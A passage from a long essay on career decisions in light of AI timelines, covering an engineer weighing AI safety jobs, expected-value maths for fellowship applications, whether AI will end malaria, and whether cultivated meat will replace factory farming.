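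The adviser says that almost everyone they advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps, but this leaves out people who followed the steps and didn't find work. The adviser also accepts that someone without relevant experience may first need a year in another job. Three months is a reasonable time to become a credible applicant, but a single hiring process can take longer.

The evidence on people who give up is thin. Seven of the 18 professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had come to feel that continuing was unsustainable. Most of the 18 had volunteered after an earlier article on hiring problems, which may have attracted people who were having trouble. The article also doesn't separate those who had already found work from those still looking, so seven in 18 isn't a dropout rate. It does show how much time and income people can give up in the attempt. Most had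 spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences, and at least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families.

Fellowships' published success rates don't show how likely the engineer is to build a career in AI safety. MATS reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, and Constellation, which runs the Astra fellowship, reports more than 80 percent for Astra's first cohort. Both figures cover only people who were chosen over most other applicants, and some of them would have found safety jobs anyway. If the engineer had an average applicant's chance of a MATS offer and then an average alum's chance of staying in the field, one application would give her about a 4 percent chance of a career in AI safety. Her assumed 30 percent chance therefore depends on applying to many places and on being a much stronger candidate for management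 posts than for research fellowships.

### Whether an application is worth the time

Pivotal published a way to decide whether to apply, in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* Its examples work out as follows:

**Value of applying = chance of acceptance × (pay + other benefits − income given up) + value of what you learn − cost of your time**

An undergraduate in the first example has a 2 percent chance of getting in. The fellowship pays £7,500, the other benefits are worth £8,000 to them, and they would give up £3,000 of part-time earnings. The application takes four hours at £20 an hour, and Pivotal values what they learn from applying at £10. The expected gain from applying is 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80, or £180, so they should apply.

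In the second example, an early-career professional has a 10 percent chance of getting in but would give up £16,000 in salary. The other benefits are worth £10,000, and the application takes three hours at £60 an hour. The result is 0.1 × £1,500 + £10 − £180, or minus £20. The professional has less reason to apply than the applicant in the first example, despite being five times as likely to get in. If the application takes two hours instead, the result is £40.

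The professional's answer depends mostly on the £10,000, which includes the good they expect to do later and can't be measured. Raising it to £12,000 adds £200. One reader objected that people who already send as many applications as they can manage would give up another application rather than an evening of leisure. For the engineer, that other application might be for a management post where her chance is much higher. She has little reason to spend her evenings applying for research fellowships.

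### Cheap tests and when to stop

Tests of fit should resemble the job. For technical research, 80,000 Hours reports rough standards from employers. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview someone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately want to interview someone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. These standards date from around 2023. AI agents can now do much of that programming, so passing such a test shows less about an applicant than it did, unless they can also explain which results to trust.

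Enjoyment takes less time to test. An appendix to tlevin's post suggests spending six hours on an open problem in alignment, and reconsidering technical research if those hours are among the worst of the week. Some people dislike one problem and enjoy another, so the engineer should try a second before she rules research out. tlevin warns against giving up because of a label such as "people person". Having hated a long project with little feedback is a better reason to give up.

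To try management, she could organise a small research project in her spare time with someone whose judgement employers trust. The people MATS interviewed gave more weight to a recommendation from such a person than to credentials, interviews or even publications. Some also wanted four-week work trials. If she can take unpaid leave for one, she and the employer will learn more than from another round of essays, and she can still go back to her job.

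It is easier to set limits before the first rejection than after the tenth. Reasonable limits for someone in her position would be:

- **Time:** she reviews the plan after 300 hours or nine months, and resigns only when she has an offer.
- **Early rejections:** she changes the type of job she applies for if ten well-matched applications produce no interview or work test. If each had a 20 percent chance of getting that far, ten failures in a row would happen only about 11 percent of the time.
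- **Late rejections:** she continues if she keeps reaching final rounds, since employers evidently see her as a serious candidate.
- **Outside opinion:** she stops if two or three people who know both her work and the field independently advise against it.

She can learn more from the stage at which she was rejected than from the rejection itself. At MATS in 2026, 90 percent of applicants passed the first stage, so failing there is a warning. 36 percent reached the last stage and mentors ranked fewer than 9 percent, so missing out at that point is little evidence that she is a poor fit. Applicants can't always tell at which stage they were rejected, because many organisations send everyone the same letter. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes an exception, ML4Good, which runs introductory courses and has seven versions of its letter for different cases, such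 as people who nearly got in, chose the wrong track or already have too much experience for the course.

Reapplying can be sensible. Mentors at MATS ranked 15.2 percent of returning applicants and 6.2 percent of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). Much of the difference may be because people who did badly the first time don't reapply, so the engineer shouldn't expect her chances to double if her application hasn't changed.

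### How quickly advice on fit goes out of date

tlevin's post shows how soon a confident recommendation can change. In June 2022, when perhaps 100 to 200 people did technical safety research full time, tlevin was about 70 percent sure that more than half of effective altruists early in their careers should try it. In May 2023, tlevin withdrew that conclusion and wrote that most of them should try to contribute to AI governance instead. The exceptions were people with outstanding research talent or a very strong fit for something else.

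tlevin still stood by much of the reasoning, including the advice to start with the most important work and rule it out only for good reasons. What changed was how tractable the two kinds of work seemed: governance more so than before, and alignment research less. Someone who had left a policy job in 2022 for two years of machine learning study would have been less than halfway through when the advice reversed. But tlevin had only recommended trying research for a few months, and someone who did that would have lost little.

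The kind of researcher in demand is changing too. The organisations MATS interviewed mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing plan. A majority of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. MATS hasn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up, though its interviewer thought that report had been broadly right.

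The recommendation to develop management skills has held up better than most. After an early correction, tlevin's original post listed management as a skill that could outweigh the case for technical research, and it was still in short supply in January 2026. The engineer therefore has more reason to build on it than to retrain for whichever research role employers want this year.

### Jobs inside AI companies

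Some of the jobs open to her are at companies that build the most advanced AI models. People who agree about the dangers of AI disagree about whether anyone should take these jobs.

Supporters point out that safety research achieves little unless developers use it. Putting it into a product is also specialised work. For instance, a change that makes a model refuse harmful requests mustn't make it worse at programming or following instructions. The people MATS interviewed thought nobody could learn to do this work outside AI companies. Employees can also argue for caution before a decision, and warn the public if the company ignores them.

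Critics reply that much of this work makes the next model easier to sell, or gives the company an excuse to release it. New employees have little say over the pace of development and may not see the most sensitive information. Someone who exposes a danger can usually do it only once, because the company will keep them away from important work afterwards. Commercial pressure also affects the research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication and worried mostly about appearances. Researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish.

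Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 brought this dispute to national attention. Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn’t the Only One* (2026). He then decided to leave the industry because he no longer believed that even Anthropic could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across many tasks, unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

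Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Coxon's decision and Hubinger's post are hard to use as evidence for either side of the career question, because the two agree on the risk and a person could respond to it by leaving or by trying to find such a plan.

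This calculation uses invented figures to illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that a company's 5,000 employees together bring powerful AI forward by a year, and that an extra year of preparation would have lowered the risk of takeover by one percentage point. The average employee then adds two in a million to the risk. The typical safety worker in the first worked example reduced it by one in ten million. A safety researcher at the company who reduces the risk by that amount does net harm if their work speeds the company up more than a twentieth as much as the average employee's does. If access to the company's models makes them ten times as effective, the threshold rises to a half. It rises further if the company would otherwise have hired someone who sped it up just as much.

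An alignment researcher may well fall below that threshold. A general operations manager probably wouldn't, because hiring staff and running offices helps the teams that build more powerful models as much as it helps the safety team. Unless the post serves only the safety team, the engineer would probably do better at one of the non-profits that can't find managers.

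## A global health worker who expects AI to solve disease

A malaria worker may hear that they should change fields because AI will soon do their job better, a reason unrelated to personal fit. Albert (2025), in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, put this argument to effective altruists. Albert wrote that anyone who expects superintelligence should also expect it to be capable of dealing with global health, poverty and pandemics. If it is aligned with human values, the argument goes, there seems little point in spending time and money on those problems now.

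One reader replied that even if AGI were five years away and certain to eradicate all diseases, many children would die of malaria first. Malaria killed 597,000 people in 2023, according to Health Policy Watch's *New malaria drug candidate exceeds cure rate for standard ACTs*, so five years at that rate would mean about three million deaths. Albert agreed that someone sure of an imminent cure should still give to malaria charities. But Albert added that nobody knows whether AI will be aligned and that a catastrophe would be worse than malaria, an argument that doesn't depend on AI curing anything.

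### Three ways AI could make the work pointless

People who think AI makes other work nearly worthless give three different reasons:

- aligned AI will solve the problem
- misaligned AI will kill everyone, so the problem won't matter
- AI will change the world so much that present plans become obsolete, so it is better to save money and wait

The main argument against leaving disease to aligned AI, besides the lives that people can save in the meantime, is that intelligence alone doesn't end a disease. Someone has to test a new medicine, make it, pay for it and get it to villages without a clinic. An AI that obeys human laws would also have to wait for people to change any law that blocked its work.

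Critics add that the argument applies equally to AI safety. If superintelligence will do medical research better than people, it should do alignment research better too, and Albert hopes to leave alignment mostly to AI. This reply is only partly convincing, because malaria research can wait until there is a superintelligence that people can trust, but somebody has to make the first one trustworthy before it gains much power. The reply works better against safety projects that would take people years but that AI could soon do in weeks.

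Misaligned AI could make global health work pointless. A nuclear war would do the same to most present work, yet few people think everyone should work on preventing one. The risk from AI may be much larger, though. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from nuclear weapons. With a one in ten risk, other work keeps roughly nine tenths of its expected value. With Christiano's even odds, it would keep about half.

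Those fractions apply to benefits that come after the catastrophe. A bed net gives most of its protection earlier, but the life it saves could still be short. A two-year-old who survives malaria in 2027 might live three more years instead of sixty. If AI turns out well, the same child could grow up with far better medicine and live longer than anyone now expects. Someone optimistic about AI therefore has an extra reason to keep people alive until it arrives.

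The possibility that AI will disrupt the world and make current plans obsolete is a good argument against some slow projects. Research on how a poor country should organise its clinics could be useless if that disruption comes next year, but very useful if it takes twenty years. The same uncertainty affects plans for AI safety, which depend on guesses about future models, companies and laws. If AI is as likely to help a health programme as to hinder it, the present plan may still be the best guess.

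Waiting also has a downside. The Global Fund's *Results Report 2026* (2026) describes how abrupt cuts in international funding during 2025 put enormous pressure on health programmes. A health service that loses its trained staff while donors wait for AI will be less able to deliver whatever AI produces.

### Undercutting and outweighing

All three arguments claim that AI *undercuts* other work, meaning that the work loses its own value. Safety work *outweighs* other work if that work keeps its value but safety work does more good. For example, a malaria programme can save as many lives as ever and still be outweighed.

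One reader raised this distinction with a group of researchers who had rejected all three arguments. The reader agreed that plenty of other work looked about as valuable as before, but called this basically irrelevant. The reader thought the main reason to prioritise AI is that it is such a big deal, and the researchers had set that reason aside. They replied that comparing whole fields was too large a project, and that they doubted safety outweighs everything else. They added that AI can make other work more valuable. For example, restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons matters more once AI can supply the missing knowledge.

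The invented comparison of two careers, in which safety work saved 296 lives in expectation, shows that the first question can settle little. The table varies only what happens to malaria if AI arrives in three years. Its last column shows how good a fit for safety work the person must be for the two careers to be equally good.

| If AI arrives in three years | Expected lives saved in malaria work | Personal fit needed in safety |
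|---|---|---|
| Malaria ends at once | 219 | 0.74 |
| Malaria ends five years later | 234 | 0.79 |
| Malaria continues for the full thirty years | 300 | 1.01 |

If AI won't cure malaria at all, the malaria total rises by 81 lives, which changes the answer here because the two careers were already close. But if a safety worker does ten times as much good as the example assumed, the safety total is 2,960 lives and no belief about malaria changes the answer. Someone who has refuted Albert's first argument therefore still has to compare the two fields.

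### Cook's model of fast and slow spending

In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), ScienceMon drew almost the opposite conclusion from Albert's. ScienceMon is a biologist who works on lung disease and has neither the technical skills nor the policy conviction for AI safety. ScienceMon argues for giving to global health now because, if superintelligence goes horribly, the biologist won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help that badly.

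Tristan Cook, who replied to the biologist, had modelled this problem a few years earlier. The model divides spending into *fast* interventions, such as pain relief, which help immediately but have little lasting effect, and *slow* interventions, such as better schooling, which produce benefits for many years. Cook assumes that only benefits that come before AGI matter.

With slightly simplified symbols, the model has three parts:

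- **Money:** dM/dt = rM − F − S. The fund M earns a return r and shrinks with spending on fast interventions (F) and slow ones (S).
- **Lasting benefits:** dB/dt = p × S^a − λB. Slow spending adds to a stock of benefits B, which fades at the rate λ.
- **Value at time t:** [(q × F)^b + B] × (chance that AGI has not arrived by t).

The constants p and q measure how much good the money does, and the exponents a and b make each extra dollar do less good than the last. The funder may also get a year's warning of AGI and spend everything left on fast interventions, so the model adds a term to the value at each date: the chance of a warning × M^b × the chance that AGI arrives then. It multiplies future value by e^(−kt) to allow for other risks, such as a different catastrophe. The best spending plan is the one with the highest total value over time.

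Cook ran two examples. In both, the fund grows by 5 percent a year, the other risks reduce future value by 3 percent a year, and there is a 50 percent chance of a warning. The best fast intervention does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run.

| | Chance of AGI | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 50% by 2040, 75% by 2061 | Some fast spending |
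| Example 2 | 50% by 2030, 75% by 2040 | More fast spending |

Part of the fast spending in the first example is unrelated to AI. Once the best slow opportunities run out, the next dollar does more good elsewhere.

As a rough calculation, suppose a slow intervention produces 1 unit of benefit in its first year and 5 percent less each year after that, for a total of 20, while a fast one produces 5 units at once. If we ignore diminishing returns and the other risks, the fast one is better when the chance of AGI is above about 16 percent a year. Cook meant the model as an illustration and says it is sensitive to its inputs.

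One critic, Jackson Wagner, thought that a funder who sees AGI coming and buys short-term welfare instead of trying to influence what happens is almost a parody. This is the outweighing argument again, and the model can't test it because safety work isn't one of its options. Wagner later told ScienceMon that he meant very large donors, and that anyone who gives to effective health charities is doing something admirable. Cook agreed that spending everything at the last minute would be a bit silly but still favoured spending faster.

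At least one large funder, Coefficient Giving, has lowered its bar for global health grants from about 2,000 to about 1,000 times the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It will now pay up to $100 to save a year of healthy life, where the old bar implied about $50. It made the change mainly because of funding it expects to receive, and secondarily because of rapid progress in AI.

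### What a bed net and a reform keep

A simpler calculation is enough for most health workers. Suppose that a programme produces equal benefits for n years, and that each year after the first there is a chance p that AI has ended the problem. The programme keeps this share of its value:

**[1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] ÷ n**

A bed net lasts about three years. If AI has a 20 percent chance of solving disease each year, the net keeps (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) ÷ 3, or about 81 percent, of its expected benefit. A reform that would produce benefits for thirty years keeps only about 17 percent. The last column is for a reform that takes five years to pass before its thirty years of benefits begin.

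| Yearly chance that AI ends the problem | Bed net, 3 years | Reform, 30 years | Reform after a 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 52% | 41% |
| 10% | 90% | 32% | 19% |
| 20% | 81% | 17% | 5% |

The reform can still be the better choice even if it loses a larger share of its benefit. If both produce the same benefit each year, then without AI the reform is worth ten times as much as the net. At 20 percent, it is still worth about twice as much, because it produces the equivalent of five full years of benefit and the net produces about two and a half. The net is worth more only if the reform takes several years to pass.

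The percentages in the first column are also easy to overestimate, because they measure the chance that AI *ends the disease*, and a disease could persist for years after superintelligence arrives.

### How soon AI could end malaria

Malaria is one of the easier problems for AI. No industry profits from malaria, whereas meat companies might use AI to defend factory farming. But ending malaria takes several steps, and by late 2026 AI had clearly shortened only the first.

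Novartis, a Swiss drugmaker, screened 2.3 million molecules to find GanLum, the first new malaria treatment in decades, according to *New malaria drug heralds resistance breakthrough* (2025). AI can now suggest which molecules to make. Cullinan (2026), in *New Open Source AI Platform Aims to Accelerate Malaria Drug Discovery*, describes a free tool from the non-profit Medicines for Malaria Venture and the company deepmirror. A chemist in Cape Town said it had saved him time and resources by helping him choose compounds. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, says it finds a candidate drug in 12 to 18 months and that traditional methods take 2.5 to 4 years (Heffernan, *AI is finding drugs faster*).

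Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has speculated that clinical trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses how likely a drug is to work with how long it takes to find out. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7 percent of final-stage trials, compared with an average of about 58 percent for all drugs. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late development, because each trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years until enough of them break a bone.

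Teslo's example fits malaria treatments less well. Researchers can tell within weeks whether a malaria patient has recovered, and GanLum's final trial ran for only 15 months, from March 2024 to June 2025. Vaccine trials take longer because researchers have to wait to see who falls ill.

AI has so far saved little time in clinical trials. *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (Axios, 2026) reports a Tufts University estimate that AI agents can shorten the development of a cancer drug by about ten weeks. Rentosertib, a lung drug that Insilico designed with AI, entered its final trial in September 2026, which will probably run until the end of 2029.

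Evidence is mixed on whether AI-discovered drugs work more often than other drugs. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. Only 40 percent passed the second, about the same as other drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more recent second-phase pass rate of 45 percent for companies built around AI, compared with 29 percent for the industry. Both samples are small. Insilico's own chief scientist says too few AI drugs have finished late trials to show a higher success rate.

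Factories can switch to a better product fairly quickly when they already make something similar. Newer types of bed net now account for 84 percent of those distributed, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026). But a new vaccine may need new factories, and there is little sign yet that AI helps build them faster.

The World Health Organization approved the first malaria vaccines in 2021. By April 2026, 25 countries were introducing them, aiming to protect 10 million children a year. In *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), Rethink Priorities finds AI most promising for new drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests, but doubts that it will fully replace trained workers and functioning supply chains. RP Research Digest's *What does AI progress mean for health systems* points out that a faster test can move the delay to treatment, because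 a clinic that diagnoses more patients has to treat more of them.

Forty-seven countries are officially free of malaria, so ending it doesn't always require a new invention. WHO warned in October 2026 that Africa was missing its malaria targets. allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) lists several reasons, including shrinking donor funds, inadequate coverage, climate change, and resistance to drugs and insecticides. AI could help a great deal with resistance, but it is much less clear how it would solve a political problem such as persuading a parliament to restore an aid budget.

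All this describes today's AI, and a superintelligence could be far faster. It might run many trials at once, design simpler factories or invent a vaccine that needs no refrigeration. But children's bodies would still take time to respond to a vaccine. Suppose it designs one within months, trials take two years, and production and delivery take three more. Malaria would then end five to six years after superintelligence arrived. A bed net handed out on the day of its arrival would wear out before then. On this timetable, even the shortest forecasts in the field barely reduce the value of bed nets, unless AI takes over.

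### When to switch, stay or move to faster work

Of three people working on malaria, one might organise net distributions, another might design drugs, and the third might be trying to change how a health ministry pays its clinics.

The **net distributor**'s work would lose almost none of its value if a cure came later. Existing tools also work quickly. Malawi recorded 1.8 million malaria cases in the first half of 2026, down from 2.4 million a year earlier, and allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026) reports that the head of the country's malaria programme credited nets and awareness campaigns. In Burkina Faso, recorded malaria deaths fell from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). The programmes may deserve only part of the credit, because malaria also varies with the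 weather and the people who credited the programmes in both countries help to run them. But the falls came within a year or two, which is soon enough to matter on almost any forecast.

The **drug designer** has the most reason to change jobs. AI is shortening drug design before the other steps, and a molecule started in 2027 may not reach patients until the mid-2030s. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that AI ends malaria, a drug that takes eight years to arrive loses more than half its expected value. Running trials would be a better use of the same training, because a promising molecule can't help anyone until someone has tested it.

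For the **reformer**, the answer depends on how long the reform takes. A reform that the ministry could adopt next year is probably worth finishing. If the reform needs five years of lobbying, and the reformer thinks there is a 20 percent chance each year that AI will end the problem, the reform keeps only 5 percent of its value. Filling gaps left by the aid cuts would produce results much sooner. GiveWell (2026), which looks for cost-effective charities, has directed around $50 million to such gaps so far this year, including some in malaria prevention.

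Some slow work becomes more valuable if AI succeeds. Wagner suggests lobbying for faster clinical trials and for getting new treatments quickly to people in poor countries who can't afford them. In Australia, for example, most early trials need approval only from an ethics committee, and Teslo heard from industry leaders that they start about twice as fast as in the US. The reformer's experience with ministries would help with this work, and there may be money for it. In June 2026, programme officer Deena Mousa invited proposals for global health projects suited to a world that AI has transformed.

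Any of the three should move into AI safety if they expect to do more good there, after allowing for personal fit and the time needed to switch. People who give great weight to future generations, or who see a high risk of takeover that they could help reduce, will often reach that conclusion. Believing that AI will cure malaria isn't enough reason to switch, because someone confident of a cure is usually also confident that AI will be aligned, which lowers the value of safety work too.

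## An animal advocate who expects AI to replace factory farming

Almost everyone would be glad to see malaria end, but most people want to keep eating meat. Factory farming, which raises animals in crowded conditions to keep food cheap, is therefore a harder test of the idea that aligned AI will solve the world's problems. An advocate who persuades supermarkets and restaurants to stop buying eggs from caged hens might expect AI to make animal farming unnecessary within ten years or so, and wonder whether to spend those years on AI safety instead.

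### From a cheap recipe to fewer farms

Her hope rests mainly on cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in steel tanks called bioreactors. She hopes AI will design a cheap way to grow the cells. Investors would then pay for factories, prices would fall below those of ordinary meat, and people would switch to cultivated meat until farms close.

AI can probably help most with the design. Moulange and McAuliffe (2026), in *AI and Cultivated Meat*, looked at what AI could do for the industry over the next five years if transformative AI doesn't arrive by then. Many open problems, such as finding a cheaper liquid to feed the cells, suit AI well. But companies keep their data secret, much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet, and the two researchers found few companies using AI this way. A more capable AI might produce the missing data by running its own experiments.

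In cultivated meat, money is scarcer than ideas. Investment fell from about $1 billion in 2021 to $74 million in 2025, while AI companies took roughly half of the world's venture capital. Believer Meats won US approval and built a factory that could make 12,000 tonnes a year, then filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Producing just 0.3 percent of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the drug industry's current bioreactor capacity. Costs are falling, and one company has tested a £12,500 bioreactor of a kind that can cost £250,000. But Moulange and McAuliffe credit this to engineers' choices of materials and sterilisation methods, with no sign that AI was responsible.

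The law may keep cultivated meat off the market even once it is cheap. Eight US states, home to more than a fifth of Americans, have banned its sale, and so have Italy and Hungary. Four EU countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block approval for the whole union. AI might cut 6 to 12 months from a two-and-a-half-year approval process by speeding up the paperwork, but faster paperwork won't persuade a parliament that wants to protect its farmers. Bans could become expensive to keep if neighbouring states gain the jobs and tax revenue.

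Meat companies can use AI too, and they have more money and data than their new competitors. Cargill already uses cameras and software to spot meat left on the bone. Some large companies might prefer to switch to cultivated meat, because cells in a tank don't catch bird flu and patents could keep competitors out. The industry's present form is also fairly new. A reader of *Incumbents Might Be Replaced During AI Takeoff, Including in Animal Agriculture* pointed out that factory farming replaced an earlier system within a few decades.

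Cultivated meat may not replace animal meat even if it becomes cheap. According to *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, the robots and cheap equipment that make cultivated meat affordable would also make animal farming cheaper. Shrimp need less than two kilos of feed for each kilo they gain, so growing shrimp cells in a tank may never save much. And if AI makes everyone rich, a small price difference won't matter. If a year of animal meat cost $10 and a year of cultivated meat cost $10.25, someone with a million dollars would choose the one they liked better. Only 13 percent of consumers would now prefer cultivated meat.

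Such surveys are a poor guide to what people will buy. In one study, which didn't include cultivated meat, meat-free meals made up 59 percent of people's choices in a hypothetical test but 36 percent of actual sales. But in another study, people preferred the taste of the burger they thought was cultivated, although both burgers they tried came from animals. Attitudes could improve once people can try cultivated meat, or get worse if it reaches supermarkets before they trust it.

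A Rethink Priorities researcher combined these obstacles in *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* by giving each step an example probability.

| Step | Example probability |
|---|---|
| AI solves the remaining science | 95% |
| Factories can produce it affordably | 85% |
| Regulators speed up | 50% |
| Political opposition eases | 40% |
| Consumers accept it | 70% |
| All five | 11% |

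The figures are illustrations, and the result depends heavily on the two about government. If both were 90 percent, the result would be 46 percent instead of 11. Multiplying also assumes that the steps are independent and that each has only one chance to happen, although a country can lift a ban ten years after passing it. The 11 percent therefore makes more sense as the chance that factory farming ends quickly than as the chance that it ever ends.

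*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* multiplies an 80 percent chance that transformative AI leads to workable cultivated meat by a 40 percent chance that most meat then comes from it or another method without living animals, which gives 32 percent. The article replies to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who put the second figure at 70 percent, which gives 56 percent. The two agree about the technology and differ only about whether people would want the meat.

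### When aligned AI helps the farmer

An aligned AI does what its users intend, and those users will include egg companies. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* points out that "efficient" can mean different things. Plants and cultivated meat look good if the aim is to feed the world with as little land and water as possible, but an AI used to raise one company's profit might pack animals more tightly or replace cows with fish. Switching to fish would harm many more animals per tonne of food, because fish are so much smaller.

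The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Lewis Bollard, who makes grants for farm animal welfare, whether he was just trying to make conditions tolerable until AI solved the problem. According to *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, Bollard answered that better technology could make farming more intensive, and that cultural and political barriers would remain even if AI invented excellent substitutes.

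People usually eat more meat as they get richer, so if AI raises incomes before substitutes are ready, the number of farmed animals could grow quickly. The same wealth might also pay for better treatment. Shoppers and companies now prefer not to pay for giving hens more space, but the cost would be trivial in a very rich society. However, people already turn down many cheap improvements, so wealth alone may not be enough.

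Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, estimated in March 2026 that if AGI goes well for humans, it has only about a 30 percent chance of also going well for animals. His estimate is mainly about wild animals. They suffer from hunger, disease and parasites whether or not farms exist, and an AI that people had asked to leave nature alone would not reduce that suffering.

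### A future too strange for farms

Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, thinks most of these forecasts describe a world that can't exist. Either AI progress slows down, or superintelligence changes everything, including governments and companies. Dickens finds it implausible that AI would transform science while a farm lobby still blocked cultivated meat in parliament. Anyone who finds superintelligence too unpredictable to plan for should also not predict that it will solve the scientific problems of cultivated meat.

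This is a good objection to the 50 and 40 percent in the table, which assume that today's regulators and politicians still have the last word. It is weaker against the argument from consumer taste. A reader named Hazo replied that if AI is aligned, humans will still be around, and many of them like their food to be as natural as possible. AI could give them real animals raised on pasture. One reader of *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* gave a different reason to doubt that farms would last. Most AI safety people they knew expected biological humans to disappear, or nearly so, even if things go well, which would leave farms with few customers. The advocate's forecast for farming therefore depends on how many biological humans will be alive.

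### Before and after the change

Dickens endorses some of the recommendations that Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West make in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*. They wrote it after Anima International, an animal charity, asked for advice on how AI should affect its work. Vaintrob and West mostly think about AI and spent about three days on the review, so they offer their conclusions as best guesses.

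Vaintrob and West separate a fairly normal period, in which today's methods still work, from a transformed one, in which most of them don't. They expect the world in 2035 to have little in common with today's. Someone whose work targets the normal period should therefore count only the benefits that arrive before the change. A promise by McDonald's to use cage-free eggs, for example, may mean nothing once the economy no longer needs human workers or McDonald's no longer exists. An analysis of Anima International's work in Poland had assumed that such promises stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West roughly adjusted this for AI and got nine years. Their simplest rule is to give no weight to results more than ten years away.

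One reader thought McDonald's might well survive and would have no obvious reason to drop the promise. One of the two reviewers replied that a 40 percent rise in egg prices already gives companies enough of an excuse to abandon such promises. Another reader expected AI to take 20 years to automate all remote work, and saw no reason to ignore benefits that come after ten years.

The same reader calculated how a cut-off would affect the value of a donation to the Shrimp Welfare Project, which gives producers machines that stun shrimp before slaughter. A donation takes about 19 months to have an effect, and the reader assumed ten years of benefit after that. Counting only the first ten years after the donation leaves 84 percent of its value, and counting only the first five leaves 34 percent. So even a fairly quick project loses most of its value for someone who expects the change by 2031.

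Vaintrob and West would count a project's effects in the transformed period only if there is a specific reason to think they would last. They reject the argument that the future could contain so many farms that even a tiny chance of preventing them is worth pursuing. They argue that a project whose effects are so poorly understood could just as easily do harm.

They see the most promise in preventing lock-in, where a bad arrangement becomes very hard to change. For example, the US government buys surplus farm products. If AI indefinitely enforced a law requiring such purchases, farms might keep raising animals that nobody wanted to eat. Well-meant rules could also do harm if they became permanent. West mentions a declaration that gives every living being a right not to have its genetic structure disrupted, which could stop people from altering farm animals to feel less pain.

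Vaintrob and West found no project against lock-in that was ready for large amounts of money, and they doubted most of the existing proposals. Campaigns against the use of sensors and AI in farming would take years to succeed. Efforts to make today's models care about animals may not affect later models, which companies might train differently. Competition could also matter more than values, just as it can bankrupt a kind farmer today. An AI with a crude concern for farm animals might keep farms running in a gentler form when they would otherwise have disappeared.

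They recommend doing more research and keeping staff and money ready for new opportunities. They also suggest raising money from AI investors and using AI in ordinary campaigns. For the long run, they would pay more attention to wild animals than to farmed ones, because people may keep nature for sentimental reasons long after farming animals has stopped being useful.

### The grantmaker who stayed

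Chris Conrad makes grants for alternatives to animal protein. In August 2026, Conrad told colleagues that there was at least a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within one to six years, and that they weren't acting as if they believed it (Conrad, 2026, *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*). Conrad compared them with funders who, before the 2024 US election, thought too little about what a second Trump presidency would mean and were then unprepared for the cuts to foreign aid.

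Conrad mainly advises grantmakers to fund work that AI will leave undone. If AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, laws and regulators will hold cultivated meat back more than science does, so grants for policy work look better. Conrad also advises grantmakers to look for unusual projects that might be 10 to 100 times as good as their usual standard if AI comes soon, and to read enough about AI that they could help if an emergency required everyone to drop their other work. Conrad wrote the post quickly and was about 70 percent confident in some version of its thesis.

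A reader called Dicentra was confused about why someone who had come to expect AI so soon would not reconsider being a grantmaker in a different field. Conrad agreed that people should reconsider, and had been reconsidering for months, but the post was for those who had decided to stay. Conrad thought few would leave, partly because they know their own field and an AI non-profit could supply better candidates for AI grantmaking. Their identity and ties to their organisations would also keep them in place. Conrad conceded that all this might still be a form of denial.

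The point about comparative advantage is sound, but it compares only two grantmaking jobs. Another reader said that someone who would be a mediocre AI grantmaker could still do something else for AI safety that achieves more than their present work, and that attracting donors to other causes might take money away from AI safety. Conrad's policy on grants may be right for a fund that has to spend its money on animals, but that doesn't settle whether Conrad should be the one spending it.

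### Joining AI safety

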